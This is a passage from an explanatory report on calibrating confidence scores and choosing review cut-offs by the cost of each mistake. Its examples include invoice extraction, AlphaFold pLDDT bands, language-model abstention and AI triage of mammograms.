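*Histogram binning* divides the scores into ranges and assigns each range its observed error rate. In the table, this oddly gives answers scoring 0.6–0.8 a lower risk than answers scoring 0.4–0.6.

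*Isotonic regression* keeps the stated risk from falling as the score rises. It pools neighbouring groups that are out of order, which here gives 48 errors among 270 answers, or 18%. In practice it starts from single outputs instead of fixed ranges, so the points where the stated risk changes depend on the data.

*Logistic scaling*, also called Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers:

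error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × score)))

With the middle of each range as its score, the best fit for these answers is about a = −3.9 and b = 4.1. A curve with two parameters needs little data but can't match every rise and fall in the error rate. This one predicts an error rate of 26% for a range in which only 15% of answers were wrong.

*Temperature scaling* works one step earlier, on the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. It divides each score by a number T, chosen on the calibration set. If two options have raw scores 3 apart, the leader gets 95.3% of the probability. With T = 2, the difference shrinks to 1.5. The same option still leads, but with 81.8%, so the stated risk rises from about 5% to 18%.

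All four methods can give an error rate that is right on average but wrong for an identifiable group. If a score of 0.3 goes with 2% errors on short questions and 14% on long ones, and the two are equally common, the fitted function will give 8% for both. Zollo and colleagues warn that a single scaling parameter can make calibration worse in some regions of the data. They propose training a second model to reject outputs that a simple function fits badly. They acknowledge that, among answers with a stated confidence of 70%, the system may reject those that are right 99% of the time and keep those that are right 70% of the time.

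### How an average hides a bad band

The standard summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts outputs into bands by stated risk, measures the gap between stated and observed error rates in every band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the band's share of the outputs:

ECE = Σ (share of outputs in band) × |observed error rate − stated error rate|

A small band hardly affects this average, even if it is the only band that anyone relies on. Say 950 of 1,000 outputs are in bands whose stated rates are exactly right. The other 50 have a stated risk of 1%, but 16 of them are wrong, so the gap is 31 points. The ECE is 0.05 × 31, or about 1.6 points, which would normally suggest excellent calibration. But if the cut-off is set to trust only the 1% band, all the trusted outputs come from the one band whose stated rate is wrong. The *maximum calibration error*,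 the largest gap in any band, would be 31 points and would reveal the problem.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports the error at each confidence level as well as the ECE. When filling gaps in proofs, several models greatly overestimated their reliability at high confidence, and the paper concludes that a rule such as "trust anything with confidence above 4" would be unsafe for them. GPT-5.2 was the exception, with an error of only 0.008 at the top level, and Claude 4.5 Opus was fairly close, at 0.05. Gemini 3 was the second-best model at the task but had an ECE of 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the result is a good reason not to infer calibration from accuracy.

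ECE has other weaknesses. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that uninformative models can minimise it trivially, as the score that gave every answer a 20% risk did above. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) adds that ECE depends on the number of bands and can be deceptively low when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 98% of the time can assign a 1% risk to every answer and have an ECE of one percentage point.

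A high ECE is more informative, because it means that the stated rates are wrong. On the questions in *MSQA*, GPT-5.2 has an ECE of 34.1 points and Qwen3-Next has 68.2. *MSQA* describes GPT-5.2's calibration as reasonable, which is true only in comparison with Qwen3-Next. Neither model's calibration justifies attaching an error rate to a label.

### Why recalibration leaves coverage unchanged

Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can't let a system trust more outputs at the same error rate, even if it makes the scores better calibrated.

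Let m be any function that turns higher scores into higher stated risks. An output's raw score is below a cut-off t exactly when its stated risk is below m(t), so the two cut-offs select the same outputs to trust. This holds for every t, so raw scores and stated risks offer the same choices of coverage and error rate. Squaring the ten scores in the opening example moves the cut-off from 0.55 to 0.3025, and the same seven answers remain trusted.

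Isotonic regression can give different scores the same stated risk, which removes some possible cut-offs and never adds a better one. Histogram binning can swap the order of whole score ranges, as it did in the table. This helps only if the new order reflects a real pattern rather than chance variation in the calibration set.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a score falls short of perfect ordering. If a model is right on a share a of all outputs, the best possible accuracy among trusted outputs at coverage c is

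1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

The model in the opening example got seven of ten answers right, so a threshold on perfectly ordered scores could have labeled seven answers trusted without any errors. With the actual scores, one of the seven trusted answers was wrong, an accuracy gap of 1/7, or about 14 percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to ambiguous inputs, a model that is too weak, wrongly ordered scores, small samples, and other factors, including distribution shift. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot correct wrong ordering. In their experiments, only calibrators that used richer information about the input improved the ordering meaningfully.

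Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because it acts before the program computes the confidence. For example, one prediction might have a single rival, 2 points behind the leader, and a confidence of 88%, while another has ten rivals, each 5 points behind, and a confidence of 94%. At a temperature of 2, these confidences become 73% and 55%, so the order reverses. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) confirms that temperature scaling can reorder predictions but finds that it rarely does.

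### The Basware invoices

The invoice system at Basware, a Finnish software company, provides a useful test of this argument. It reads PDF invoices and sends those with low confidence scores to a person. *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen, 2023) reports that a new confidence score raised the share of invoices processed automatically from 65.6% to 73.2% without increasing the error rate. The title and abstract emphasise calibration, so a reader could easily credit the gain to it.

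The underlying system has six image models. For every field, such as the tax or the total, each model produces a heatmap of where on the page it expects to find the information. The old score used simple statistics of the heat. The new one takes four steps:

1. For each of five important fields, a small neural network compares the six heatmaps and condenses them into 24 numbers.
2. The program adds 21 statistics about the heatmaps and 6 that the system already recorded about the models' predictions. This makes 51 numbers per field and 255 per invoice.
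3. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, uses all 255 numbers to predict whether the system got all five fields right.
4. Beta calibration, a function with three parameters, converts that prediction into a probability.

The AUROC rose from 0.795 to 0.911, so the ranking improved. Steps 1 to 3 must account for this. They add information to the score about how the heatmaps differ and about dependencies between fields. Beta calibration comes last and, in its usual form, preserves order, so it cannot have added to the coverage, but it made the probabilities far more accurate.

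The gain is worthwhile because about 1,800 more of the 24,000 test invoices would need no manual checking, which would cut the manual share by roughly a fifth. However, Kivimäki and colleagues used only single-page invoices with known templates, so the improvement on Basware's full workload could be larger or smaller.

They also say that selecting outputs doesn't strictly require calibration. They think calibration makes it easier to choose a threshold, because an uncalibrated score needs a new threshold whenever the data shift significantly or developers retrain the model. That advantage seems modest, since the calibration function would need refitting at the same times.

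### What a set of bands has to show

Kivimäki and colleagues checked their probabilities by sorting the test invoices into 20 bands of about 1,200 and calculating a 95% interval for the gap in each. All 20 intervals included zero. This took some luck as well as good calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated score has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one interval that excludes zero, if the intervals are independent.

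An interval is the minimum that a band needs alongside its observed error rate. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an evaluator has to mark about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

outputs from that band. For a 5% error rate and a margin of 2 points, this is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456.

| Expected error rate | Margin | Marked outputs needed in the band |
|---|---|---|
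| 1% | ±0.5 points | 1,521 |
| 5% | ±2 points | 456 |
| 5% | ±1 point | 1,825 |
| 20% | ±5 points | 246 |
| 20% | ±2 points | 1,537 |

If only one output in 20 falls in the band, getting 456 from the band by random sampling means marking about 9,100 outputs. If the sample is drawn only from the band, 456 are enough. The formula gives an estimate, which is unreliable when a band contains very few errors, but a guarantee needs bounds that hold with a stated probability.

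The error rates must also rise from the most trusted band to the least. In the invented calibration set, the five original ranges fail this test because a range with a 20% error rate comes before one with 15%. After isotonic regression merges those two, the remaining four bands have error rates of 2% (±1.4 points), 8% (±3.4), 18% (±4.6) and 50% (±11). These rise in order, and their intervals don't overlap. The developer should still confirm the rates on fresh answers, because the 1,000 answers used to estimate them also determined which ranges to merge.

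Bands with similar error rates take many marked outputs to tell apart. Two bands with true error rates of 5% and 7% would need about 2,200 marked outputs each for an 80% chance of showing a significant difference. Even then, the distinction is worth keeping only if somebody would treat a 7% risk differently from a 5% one.

Mistakes in the answer key matter most in the highest-confidence band. Kivimäki and colleagues note that people had entered some of the invoices' reference values wrongly, so a few high-confidence "errors" may have been correct. If the key and the model are each wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, evaluators will observe an error rate of about 2%, twice the model's true rate. If the key and the model share a mistake, evaluators won't count it, so the observed rate can also be too low.

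### AlphaFold's confidence bands

AlphaFold, which DeepMind opened to researchers in 2021, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Its confidence bands are among the best-studied trust labels in science. The AlphaFold2 version gives each *residue*, or amino acid in the protein chain, a score from 0 to 100 called *pLDDT*. A higher score means higher confidence, the reverse of an uncertainty score.

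A pLDDT of 90 is a prediction that a residue would score 90 on another measure, the lDDT, not a 90% chance of being right. Researchers can calculate the lDDT only once they have an experimental structure. They take the atoms near a residue in that structure and calculate the share of the distances between them that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). The lDDT is the average of the four shares. If 12, 16, 19 and 20 of 20 distances are within these limits, the shares are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, and the lDDT is about 84. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that part of the network learns to predict this score by training on examples with known crystal structures.

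Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, tested pLDDT on 10,215 protein chains that AlphaFold had not trained on. The best straight line through the 2.76 million residues was

lDDT = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9,

so a pLDDT of 90 went with an average lDDT of 88.9, and 70 with 69.6. The score is therefore well calibrated on average. The correlation across residues was 0.73, which leaves a good deal of scatter around those averages.

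Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin (2024), in *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality*, compared scores for whole structures with observed quality. The correlation was 0.97 for single chains but only 0.67 for complexes of several chains. AlphaFold overrated many of the complexes, including a poor one by 74 points out of 100. Part of the overestimate may come from comparing pLDDT with a stricter measure that counts all the atoms. Even so, a pLDDT score for a complex deserves less trust than the same score for a single chain.

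For the four bands below, the shares of human protein residues come from *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold*, and the explanations come from Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues.

| Band | pLDDT | What the developers expect | Share of residues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Above 90 | Correct backbone, with about 80% of side chains correctly oriented | 39% |
| Confident | 70–90 | Generally correct backbone | 24% |
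| Low | 50–70 | No separate standard | 10% |
| Very low | Below 50 | Probably no fixed structure in isolation | 27% |

The bands are in a sensible order, but they don't share a single error rate. The cut-off at 90 concerns side chains, the one at 70 concerns the backbone, and a score below 50 is mostly a prediction that the region has no stable shape. Even in the "very high" confidence band, about one in five side chains could be wrongly oriented, which matters to a chemist designing a drug to fit between them.

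#### The top band against experiments

Terwilliger and colleagues, in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared the very-high-confidence parts of AlphaFold's predictions with 102 crystal structures. The positions of the main backbone atoms differed by a median of 0.6 Å, and about 10% were off by more than 2 Å. Both figures were about twice as high as those for pairs of crystal structures with the same components but different crystal packing.

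Even two experiments on the same protein disagree by more than 2 Å for roughly 5% of atoms, so it would be unfair to count all of AlphaFold's 10% as mistakes. Terwilliger is more critical in Berkeley Lab's *When is AI alone adequate for answering scientific questions?*, where he describes about 10% of the highest-confidence predictions as having very substantial errors that rule out detailed uses such as drug discovery. His colleague Paul Adams says in the same article that the models are very useful for broad comparisons in the study of evolution, so whether a label is good enough can depend on what a scientist uses the prediction for.

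Some of the large differences came from distorted shapes or from compact parts of the protein, called domains, that sat at the wrong angle to each other. pLDDT concerns distances between neighbouring atoms, which hardly change when a whole domain rotates, so it was never meant to detect a wrong angle between domains. EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*, a training page from the institute that hosts the predictions, recommends a different score for the positions of domains. But Terwilliger and colleagues also found errors in local backbone and side-chain shape, which pLDDT should reflect.

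Another problem is that a protein can have more than one correct shape. EMBL-EBI gives the example of 4E-BP2, which has no fixed structure until it binds to a partner. AlphaFold2 predicts the bound shape with high confidence, having been trained on it. Whether this counts as an error depends on which state the user is studying.

#### Usable predictions below 70

Many structural biologists discard residues that score below 70 before using a prediction in their experiments. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, looked at what they would be throwing away. The researchers sorted low-scoring residues by how tightly they packed against the rest of the protein and by how many physically implausible features they had. This produced three main types:

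- **Near-predictive** regions pack like real protein and can be almost correct.
- **Barbed wire** consists of wide loops with impossible geometry, and its coordinates are worthless.
- **Pseudostructure** looks like fragments of real structure but lacks the contacts that hold such structure together.

Barbed wire is more common than near-predictive structure below a pLDDT of about 50 and less common above it. A cut-off at 50 would therefore remove most of the barbed wire and keep most of the near-predictive residues. Pseudostructure occurs at scores from 20 to 70, so no pLDDT cut-off can isolate it. Packing separates it from the near-predictive residues because packing is a second source of information, as the extra heatmap features were for Basware.

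Williams and colleagues found 551 human proteins with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues. Only 129 had any experimental structure, and that structure covered a substantial part of the low-scoring region in just 35. Some predictions matched the experimental structure strikingly well, including those for two parts of a protein complex called eukaryotic translation initiation factor 3. These matches show that the 70 cut-off produces false alarms. The available cases are too few and unrepresentative to show how many, because proteins that fold stably tend to get both high scores and experimental structures.

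Williams and colleagues still consider a score of 70 good enough for most uses. They caution that AlphaFold3 may give these regions higher scores, so their categories apply only partly to it.

### The objection to cutting a score into bands

Statisticians have argued for decades against dividing continuous measurements into groups. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, call it "a bad idea" in their subtitle, mainly because it loses information. Splitting a normally distributed measurement at the median makes the analysis only 65% as efficient, which is like discarding a third of the data. For an exponential distribution, which has many low values and a long tail, the efficiency falls to 48%. Many uncertainty scores are distributed roughly this way.

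They also object that a cut-off gives nearly identical scores different labels. It separates AlphaFold residues at 69.9 and 70.1, just as a cut-off of 0.55 separated answers at 0.54 and 0.56. They object too that a band hides the variation within it. Residues at 70.1 and 89.9 share a label, but their expected lDDT differs by 19 points according to the line that Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues fitted.

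Giannoni and colleagues found a "best" threshold in simulated data where none existed. Searching for the best threshold also exaggerates the difference between the groups it separates. Royston and colleagues looked for the age that best divided 207 patients with a liver disease into higher and lower risk of death. After they adjusted for other factors, the best cut-off was 65, and the older group's risk appeared to be 4.2 times that of the younger. When they chose the cut-off on one half of the patients and applied it to the other, the median estimate over 50 repeats was 1.8 times. A developer who picks the threshold with the largest difference between trusted and flagged outputs should expect a similar drop on new data.

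These are strong arguments against using labels for analysis. Anyone who studies how uncertainty relates to error, or feeds the score into another model, should keep the score. The arguments are much weaker when someone has to choose between two actions and needs a cut-off anyway. Royston and colleagues themselves call two classes "necessary and sensible in clinical settings", and *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* makes the same distinction.

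Different users need different cut-offs, but a label without its score imposes the developer's choice on all of them. Adding more bands reduces the problem. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, say that four or five groups can lose quite little information. Publishing the score beside the label largely solves the problem, at least for users who know what the score means. The database described in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* gives a pLDDT for every residue, so Williams and colleagues could consider cut-offs below 70 and find a use for one at 50.

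A cut-off also needs a stated reason. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* reviewed 118 studies and found that 67 had cut at least one continuous measurement into categories, 56 of them without giving a rationale. AlphaFold's cut-offs at 90 and 70 each come with a claim about side chains or the backbone, so other researchers could test them.

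## Choosing a cut-off from the cost of each mistake

AlphaFold's cut-offs are based on claims about protein structure. When a label decides whether an output goes to a reviewer, the costs of reviews and mistakes can justify the cut-off.

### When a review is worth its price

Suppose a review costs c and an uncaught error costs C. An output with probability p of being wrong costs pC on average if the user trusts it. Flagging it costs c, assuming that the reviewer finds and fixes any error. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

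p > c / C.

If a review costs c = 5 and trusting a wrong answer costs C = 100, the cut-off is a 5% risk of error. The units can be dollars or minutes, since only the ratio matters. Trusting an answer with an 8% risk costs 8 on average, so it is worth spending 5 on a review. An answer with a 2% risk should go straight to the user, because trusting it costs only 2 on average.

This is usually called Chow's rule. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting inputs to a pattern-recognition system, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) credits him with the cost-based version.

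The 1,000 invented answers from the recalibration example also illustrate this rule. After isotonic regression, they fell into four bands, with error rates of 2% (400 answers), 8% (250), 18% (270) and 50% (80).

| Bands flagged | Reviews | Errors trusted | Total cost, reviewers catch all errors | Total cost, reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 116 | 11,600 | 11,600 |
| 50% | 80 | 76 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
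| 18% and 50% | 350 | 28 | 4,550 | **8,950** |
| 8%, 18% and 50% | 600 | 8 | **3,800** | 9,200 |
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 10,800 |

If reviewers catch a share s of the errors they see, a review saves spC instead of pC, and the cut-off becomes c/(sC). With s = 0.5, the cut-off doubles to 10%, and the 8% band is no longer worth reviewing. Weak reviewers are therefore a reason to flag less, although most organisations' instinct is probably to flag more. If the same reviewers also make one correct answer in 100 wrong, the cut-off rises to about 12%.

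The 5% limit applies to the risk of each answer, and only 2% of the trusted answers here are wrong. A developer who instead loosened the cut-off until 5% of trusted answers were wrong would trust the whole 8% band and some of the 18% band. Each trusted answer would then cost 5 on average, the same as a review, so the total would be 5,000 and the labels would save nothing compared with reviewing everything.

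Different errors can also have different costs. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule, which is to multiply the probability of each possible error by its cost, add up the results and flag the output if the sum exceeds the cost of a review. If a review costs more than 4 but less than 10, an output with a 4% risk of an error costing 100 passes, because its expected cost is 4. An output with a 1% risk of an error costing 1,000 has an expected cost of 10, so it needs a review even though it is less likely to be wrong.

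When all errors are equally bad, the right score is one minus the probability of the chosen answer. Entropy can differ between answers that have the same score. Suppose a model gives its first choice 60% on two questions, with the other 40% going to a single alternative on one and split equally among four on the other. The risk of error is 40% both times, but the entropy is 0.67 nats in the first case and 1.23 in the second. A cut-off at 1 nat would separate two answers that Chow's rule treats alike. Estienne and colleagues also use the rule to explain why entropy over meanings works better than entropy over exact wordings. An answer is wrong for the user when its meaning is wrong, so the relevant probability is that of the meaning.

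*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds make sense if, for example, a classifier is overconfident about one disease and accurate about another.

### Using a raw score

A developer can apply the same costs to a score that isn't a probability. The *likelihood ratio* of a score is the share of wrong outputs that have that score, divided by the share of correct outputs that have it. Multiplying it by base rate / (1 − base rate) gives the odds that an output with that score is wrong. Flagging is cheaper when those odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed error, so the rule is to flag when

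likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error) × (1 − base rate) / base rate.

Each cost is measured relative to the cost of the right label. A false alarm adds 5, and a missed error adds 95, because flagging the output would have cost 5 anyway. With 116 errors in 1,000 answers, a band needs review if its likelihood ratio exceeds (5/95) × (884/116), or about 0.40. The 8% band contains 17% of the wrong answers and 26% of the correct ones, a ratio of 0.66, so it needs review. The 2% band has a ratio of 0.16, so it does not, and both labels are the same as before.

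The slope of the ROC curve at a given cut-off is the likelihood ratio at that score. Lowering the cut-off slightly moves the point on the curve up by the share of wrong outputs newly flagged and right by the share of correct outputs newly flagged. The costs of each mistake and the base rate of errors determine the slope at which to stop lowering the cut-off, and that slope is steeper when errors are rare.

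A single cut-off is enough only if the error rate keeps rising with the uncertainty score. Before isotonic regression, answers scoring 0.4–0.6 had a 20% error rate and those scoring 0.6–0.8 had a 15% error rate. If that reversal were real and a review cost 17% as much as an error, flagging the lower range for review and trusting the higher one would cost the least.

### The prices hidden in common rules

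Many developers use a standard selection rule without stating how bad each kind of mistake is. But any cut-off implies how bad they are relative to each other, because flagging outputs from risk p upward makes sense only if one missed error is as bad as (1 − p)/p false alarms.

**Youden's index** picks the threshold with the largest gap between sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. *Context-Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* describes it as giving equal weight to false positives and false negatives, but the weights are equal only for the rates, not for individual mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong (a 2% base rate), one missed error lowers sensitivity by 1/20, while one false alarm among the 980 correct outputs raises the false-alarm rate by 1/980, so one missed error counts as much as 49 false alarms.

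Maximizing Youden's index gives one missed error the same weight as (1 − base rate)/base rate false alarms. With calibrated risks, this flags every output that is riskier than average. If a better model cuts the base rate of errors from 10% to 2%, a missed error counts as much as 49 false alarms instead of 9, although the harm from each error may be the same. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (2010) questions whether this ratio always matches what the decision-maker wants, and recommends that researchers state their own.

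**F1** is the harmonic mean of flag precision and sensitivity. It equals twice the number of caught errors divided by the number of flagged outputs plus the number of wrong ones. Flagging one more output with risk p adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the cut-off that maximizes F1 is a risk of half the maximum F1. If a score's maximum F1 is 0.8, the cut-off is 40%, which treats a missed error as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If the maximum is only 0.2, the cut-off is 10% and a missed error counts as 9 times as bad. The weight given to a missed error therefore depends on how good the detector is, which is hard to justify.

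A **fixed detection rate**, such as catching 95% of errors, implicitly accepts however many extra reviews it takes to catch the last error needed to reach the target. That number can be very high if the last few errors are mixed in with outputs that look safe. Flagging a **top percentile** of scores fixes the total number of reviews, so the number of extra reviews implicitly accepted per additional error caught changes whenever the model does.

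The table applies these rules to the 1,000 answers, assuming constant risk within each band. The last column uses a review cost of 5 and an error cost of 100.

| Rule | Answers flagged | Risk at the cut-off | Price of a missed error, in false alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum F1 | 80 | 20% | 3.9 | 8,000 |
| Top 10% of scores | 100 | 18% | 4.6 | 7,740 |
| Youden's index | 350 | 11.6% | 7.6 | 4,550 |
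| Stated costs | 600 | 5% | 19 | 3,800 |
| 95% of errors caught | About 710 | 2% | 49 | About 4,130 |

The Parkinson's study also describes a "prevalence-matched" cut-off, which flags as many people as have the condition, so that false positives and false negatives roughly cancel. This helps researchers estimate how common the condition is. According to the study, neither this cut-off nor Youden's index is intended for clinical screening or diagnosis, where the two mistakes usually have different consequences.

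### Confidence targets for language models

An exam can build the same rule into its marking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling a model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points for answering, which is positive only when p > t. The number t is the *confidence target*. A target of 0.5 sets the penalty at 1 point, 0.75 at 3 and 0.9 at 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for a target of 0.75, which is a slip.) In terms of Chow's rule, t is 1 − c/C, so a review cost of 5 and an error cost of 100 correspond to a target of 0.95 and a penalty of 19.

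Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers, which makes t zero and any guess worthwhile. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave even partial credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that this scoring rewards developers for building models that guess.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the argument, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong. o4-mini is more accurate, but if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. The two models score the same when a wrong answer loses about 0.08 points, so o4-mini is preferable only if a wrong answer does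 less than about 8% as much harm as a right answer does good.

The same work tested four larger models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with the marking scheme in the prompt. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. These scores may not apply to stronger models released since.

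In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could fix this, using Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. One approach used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to decline, with the penalty as part of the reward. The other left the model unchanged and trained a separate *selector* on 8,000 marked answers to predict whether an answer was right. They compared both with a filter based on the original model's judgement of whether its own answer was true, recalibrated on 500 marked answers.

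Across confidence targets of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised average coverage on 2,000 trivia questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers given from 23.0% to 14.5%. At the 0.65 target, coverage hardly changed, but the error rate fell from 23.0% to 16.2%. At 0.85, the filter had let through only two answers, whereas the selector answered 20.9% of the questions and got 11.3% of those wrong.

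The reinforcement-learning results were inconclusive. Changes to the training recipe helped on average, but the direction of the effect varied across the three training runs. Terven and colleagues point out a difficulty with the method, which compares several responses to the same question. If all the responses are answers, a higher penalty setting lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison provides no information about the penalty.

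The selector did less well on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches. It scored better than the filter but still slightly below zero, so declining every question would again have been better. The selector's ranking was much better than the original score's, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648, but the resulting label was still not worth using at the requested targets.

### Judging a system by what it costs

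Estienne and colleagues argue that results like this are a reason to stop reporting accuracy and AUROC as separate figures. They would judge the whole system by its expected cost per output, which is

coverage × average cost of a trusted output + (1 − coverage) × cost of a review.

For the best policy in the first table, this is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8.

They object especially to comparing AUROCs between systems that give different answers. If a developer eliminates a model's most obvious errors, the subtle ones remain, so the AUROC can fall even though users are better off, while expected cost would reflect the improvement.

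This argument is convincing for choosing between finished systems, but it isn't a reason to avoid using AUROC to compare several scores on the same set of answers.

### Net benefit

Medicine has its own version of expected cost. *Net benefit* counts the errors that a cut-off catches and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them at the price that the cut-off implies. For n outputs and a cut-off at risk t, it is

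caught errors / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t).

Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, trace the formula to an 1884 publication by Peirce. In medicine, the threshold is t = L/(L + P), where L is the loss from treating a healthy person and P is the benefit from treating a sick one. A loss of 5 and a benefit of 95 give a threshold of 5%.

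At that cut-off, each false alarm counts as 1/19 of a caught error. Flagging 600 of the 1,000 answers catches 108 errors with 492 false alarms, so the net benefit is 0.108 − 0.492/19, or 0.082. This is equivalent to catching 82 errors per 1,000 answers without any false alarms. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of 0, and flagging everything has a net benefit of 0.069. A trust label is useful only if its net benefit is higher than both, and neither sensitivity nor AUROC can show whether it is.

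### Ruling out mammograms

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) examined a choice with much higher stakes in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so a hospital could save a lot of work by letting an AI system rule out the lowest-risk scans, which no radiologist would then read. In this report's terms, a ruled-out scan is a trusted output, and a cancer among the ruled-out scans is a missed error.

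The researchers scored 114,229 past mammograms from one institution with Mirai, an open model that estimates the risk of cancer within a year. There were 864 cancers. Because radiologists had already read every scan, the researchers could work out in three steps what a given cut-off would have changed:

1. Count the cancers among the ruled-out scans.
2. Subtract those that the radiologists had missed anyway.
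3. Subtract the extra cancers that radiologists might find among the remaining scans, since they would have fewer to read and a higher share would show cancer.

Nobody knows the size of the effect in step 3. For their main figures, Bernstein and colleagues assumed that, among the remaining scans, radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed.

| | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.20 (Youden's index) |
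|---|---|---|
| Scans ruled out | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, found by radiologists in normal care | 30 | 141 |
| Extra cancers found, under the 30% assumption | 39 | 20 |
| Net change in missed cancers | About 9 fewer | 121 more |

Youden's index counts one missed cancer as equal to 131 false alarms here, because there are 131 healthy scans for every cancerous one. The table suggests that this weighting is not cautious. Raising the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.20 saves another 44,093 readings but misses about 130 more cancers, or one for every 340 readings saved. I doubt many patients would accept that exchange.

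The more cautious cut-off depends heavily on the assumption that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they used to miss. If they found only 10%, a cut-off of 0.05 would lead to about 17 more missed cancers, and the hospital could rule out only about 21% of scans without missing more cancers than before. If they found 70%, it could rule out 53%. The study simulated both cut-offs on old scans, so no radiologist worked with either one.

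Bernstein and colleagues avoid assigning a value to a missed cancer because they consider such values hard to define and hard to justify, economically or ethically. They instead allow no net increase in missed cancers. That position is easier to defend in public, but it still implies a value. Raising the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.06 would save 6,007 readings and miss about 12 more cancers. A hospital that declines to raise it has judged a missed cancer to be worse than about 480 extra readings, which seems reasonable. A higher cut-off could also reduce unnecessary follow-up tests. At 0.20, the ruled-out group included 5,803 women without cancer whom radiologists had called back for more tests.

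### Reviewers' time and attention

A fixed cost per review assumes that more reviewers are always available. If a team can check only 100 of the 1,000 answers, staffing sets the cut-off, as at the help desk, but the team can still use the rule to estimate what more staff would be worth. The next answer in the queue has an 18% risk of error, so reviewing it would save 18 on average and cost 5. Extra reviews remain worthwhile until the team has checked 600 answers, because the next one would save only 2.

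The effect of false alarms on attention is harder to estimate. People who see many of them may start to dismiss flags without looking properly, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. The catch rate s then depends on how many outputs the system flags, so a developer can't choose the cut-off by considering each output separately.

Suppose reviewers check 350 answers and catch 95% of the errors in them. The total cost, including the errors they miss, is 4,990. Checking 600 answers at the same catch rate would reduce the cost to 4,340. But if the catch rate fell below about 89%, checking 600 answers would cost more than checking 350 at 95%. A small drop in attention has this much effect because it applies to every error on the list, including obvious ones that reviewers used to catch.

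In the mammogram data, radiologists working in normal care called back 90% of the women with cancer whose Mirai score was above 0.20, but only 63% of those with a lower score. This probably reflects how visible the cancers were more than how alert the radiologists were. Even so, reviewing a low-scoring scan is less useful than its risk alone suggests, because the radiologist is less likely to find a cancer that is there. Step 3 of the calculation assumes the reverse of alarm fatigue, that radiologists get better at finding cancers when they read fewer normal scans. Bernstein and colleagues say that measuring this effect would require having radiologists read scans with and without the AI system, at several cut-offs.

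### When nobody knows the costs

The main objection to this method is that people rarely know how much harm a mistake will do. Kalai and colleagues concede that penalties based on real harm would be impractical, because the harm depends on the application and the user. They settle for openly stating a somewhat arbitrary penalty.

When someone has a decision to make, it is better to calculate the result over a range of penalties for mistakes. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 answers, with the best policy for each penalty in bold.

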